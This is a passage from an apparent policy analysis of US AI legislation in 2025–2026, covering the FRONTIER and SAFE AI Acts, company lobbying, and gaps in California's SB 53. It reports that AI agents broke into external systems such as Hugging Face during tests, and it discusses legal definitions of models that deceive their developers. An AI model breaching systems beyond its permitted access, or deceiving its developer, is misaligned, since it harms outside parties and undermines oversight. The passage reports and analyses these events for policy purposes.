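| 2025 moratorium | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| June 2026 draft | No laws on developing AI models for three years | Duties similar to those in state laws | Sponsors split it up |
| December 2026 bills | Stronger laws stay in force | Evaluations and power to block models | Pending |

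Wiener dropped provisions on liability, outside checks and limits on release in 2025, but all three were back in federal bills a year later. This supports the view that safety advocates had conceded these points without changing their minds. The evidence is indirect, because the federal sponsors are different people from Wiener and safety advocates may also have drawn new conclusions from what happened in 2026.

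The stronger terms came with less Republican support. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not signed up to the revised one, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Advocates who rejected a weak draft law in June still have no federal law, although Leicht thought the draft would probably have failed anyway.

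The companies' position is hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. But a rule that slowed all the companies would not necessarily ruin them, and it would protect each from its rivals, as the ozone treaty did for DuPont.

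In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought business interests had outweighed safety. Anthropic may instead have wanted a bill that could pass. Either way, a company's statement about how serious a risk is was a poor guide to the rules it would propose.

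### Did the 2026 incidents act as a shock?

In the summer of 2026, AI models entered external computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the framework's terms, this was an internal shock.

The Hugging Face incident drew lawmakers' attention. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills and says that lawmakers proposed them particularly after the incident. The sponsors of one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, cited the incident by name. Other proposals included a requirement to keep a way to shut systems down, which SB 53 had dropped, and a permanent ban on building superintelligence.

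There is less evidence that the incidents changed policy. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June, so the incidents cannot explain its main ideas. About a month after that draft appeared, Leicht already described a "licensing regime by executive fiat", in which the Trump administration informally decided which models companies could release. In mid-September the president called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said Congress could not rush. No AI safety bill had reached the House floor.

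Much else had changed by the time the stronger bills came. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, the chief executives had asked for a slowdown, and Democrats had won the November elections. The public had also favoured more regulation before the incidents. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little. The incidents probably made it easier for politicians to act on an existing worry, but no one can say how much easier.

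The clearest change since then has come from the White House. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. California legislators had removed a requirement for such audits, starting in 2030, from SB 53. The administration may have learned from the incidents that companies' own checks were inadequate, or it may equally have responded to voters. A White House order is easier to withdraw than a law, so if the audits continue after attention fades, learning will be the more likely explanation.

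The incidents also exposed a gap in SB 53. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test probably does not count as a critical safety incident under that law unless someone is killed or injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and developers would have had 72 hours to report it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it does not have to review the definition of an incident.
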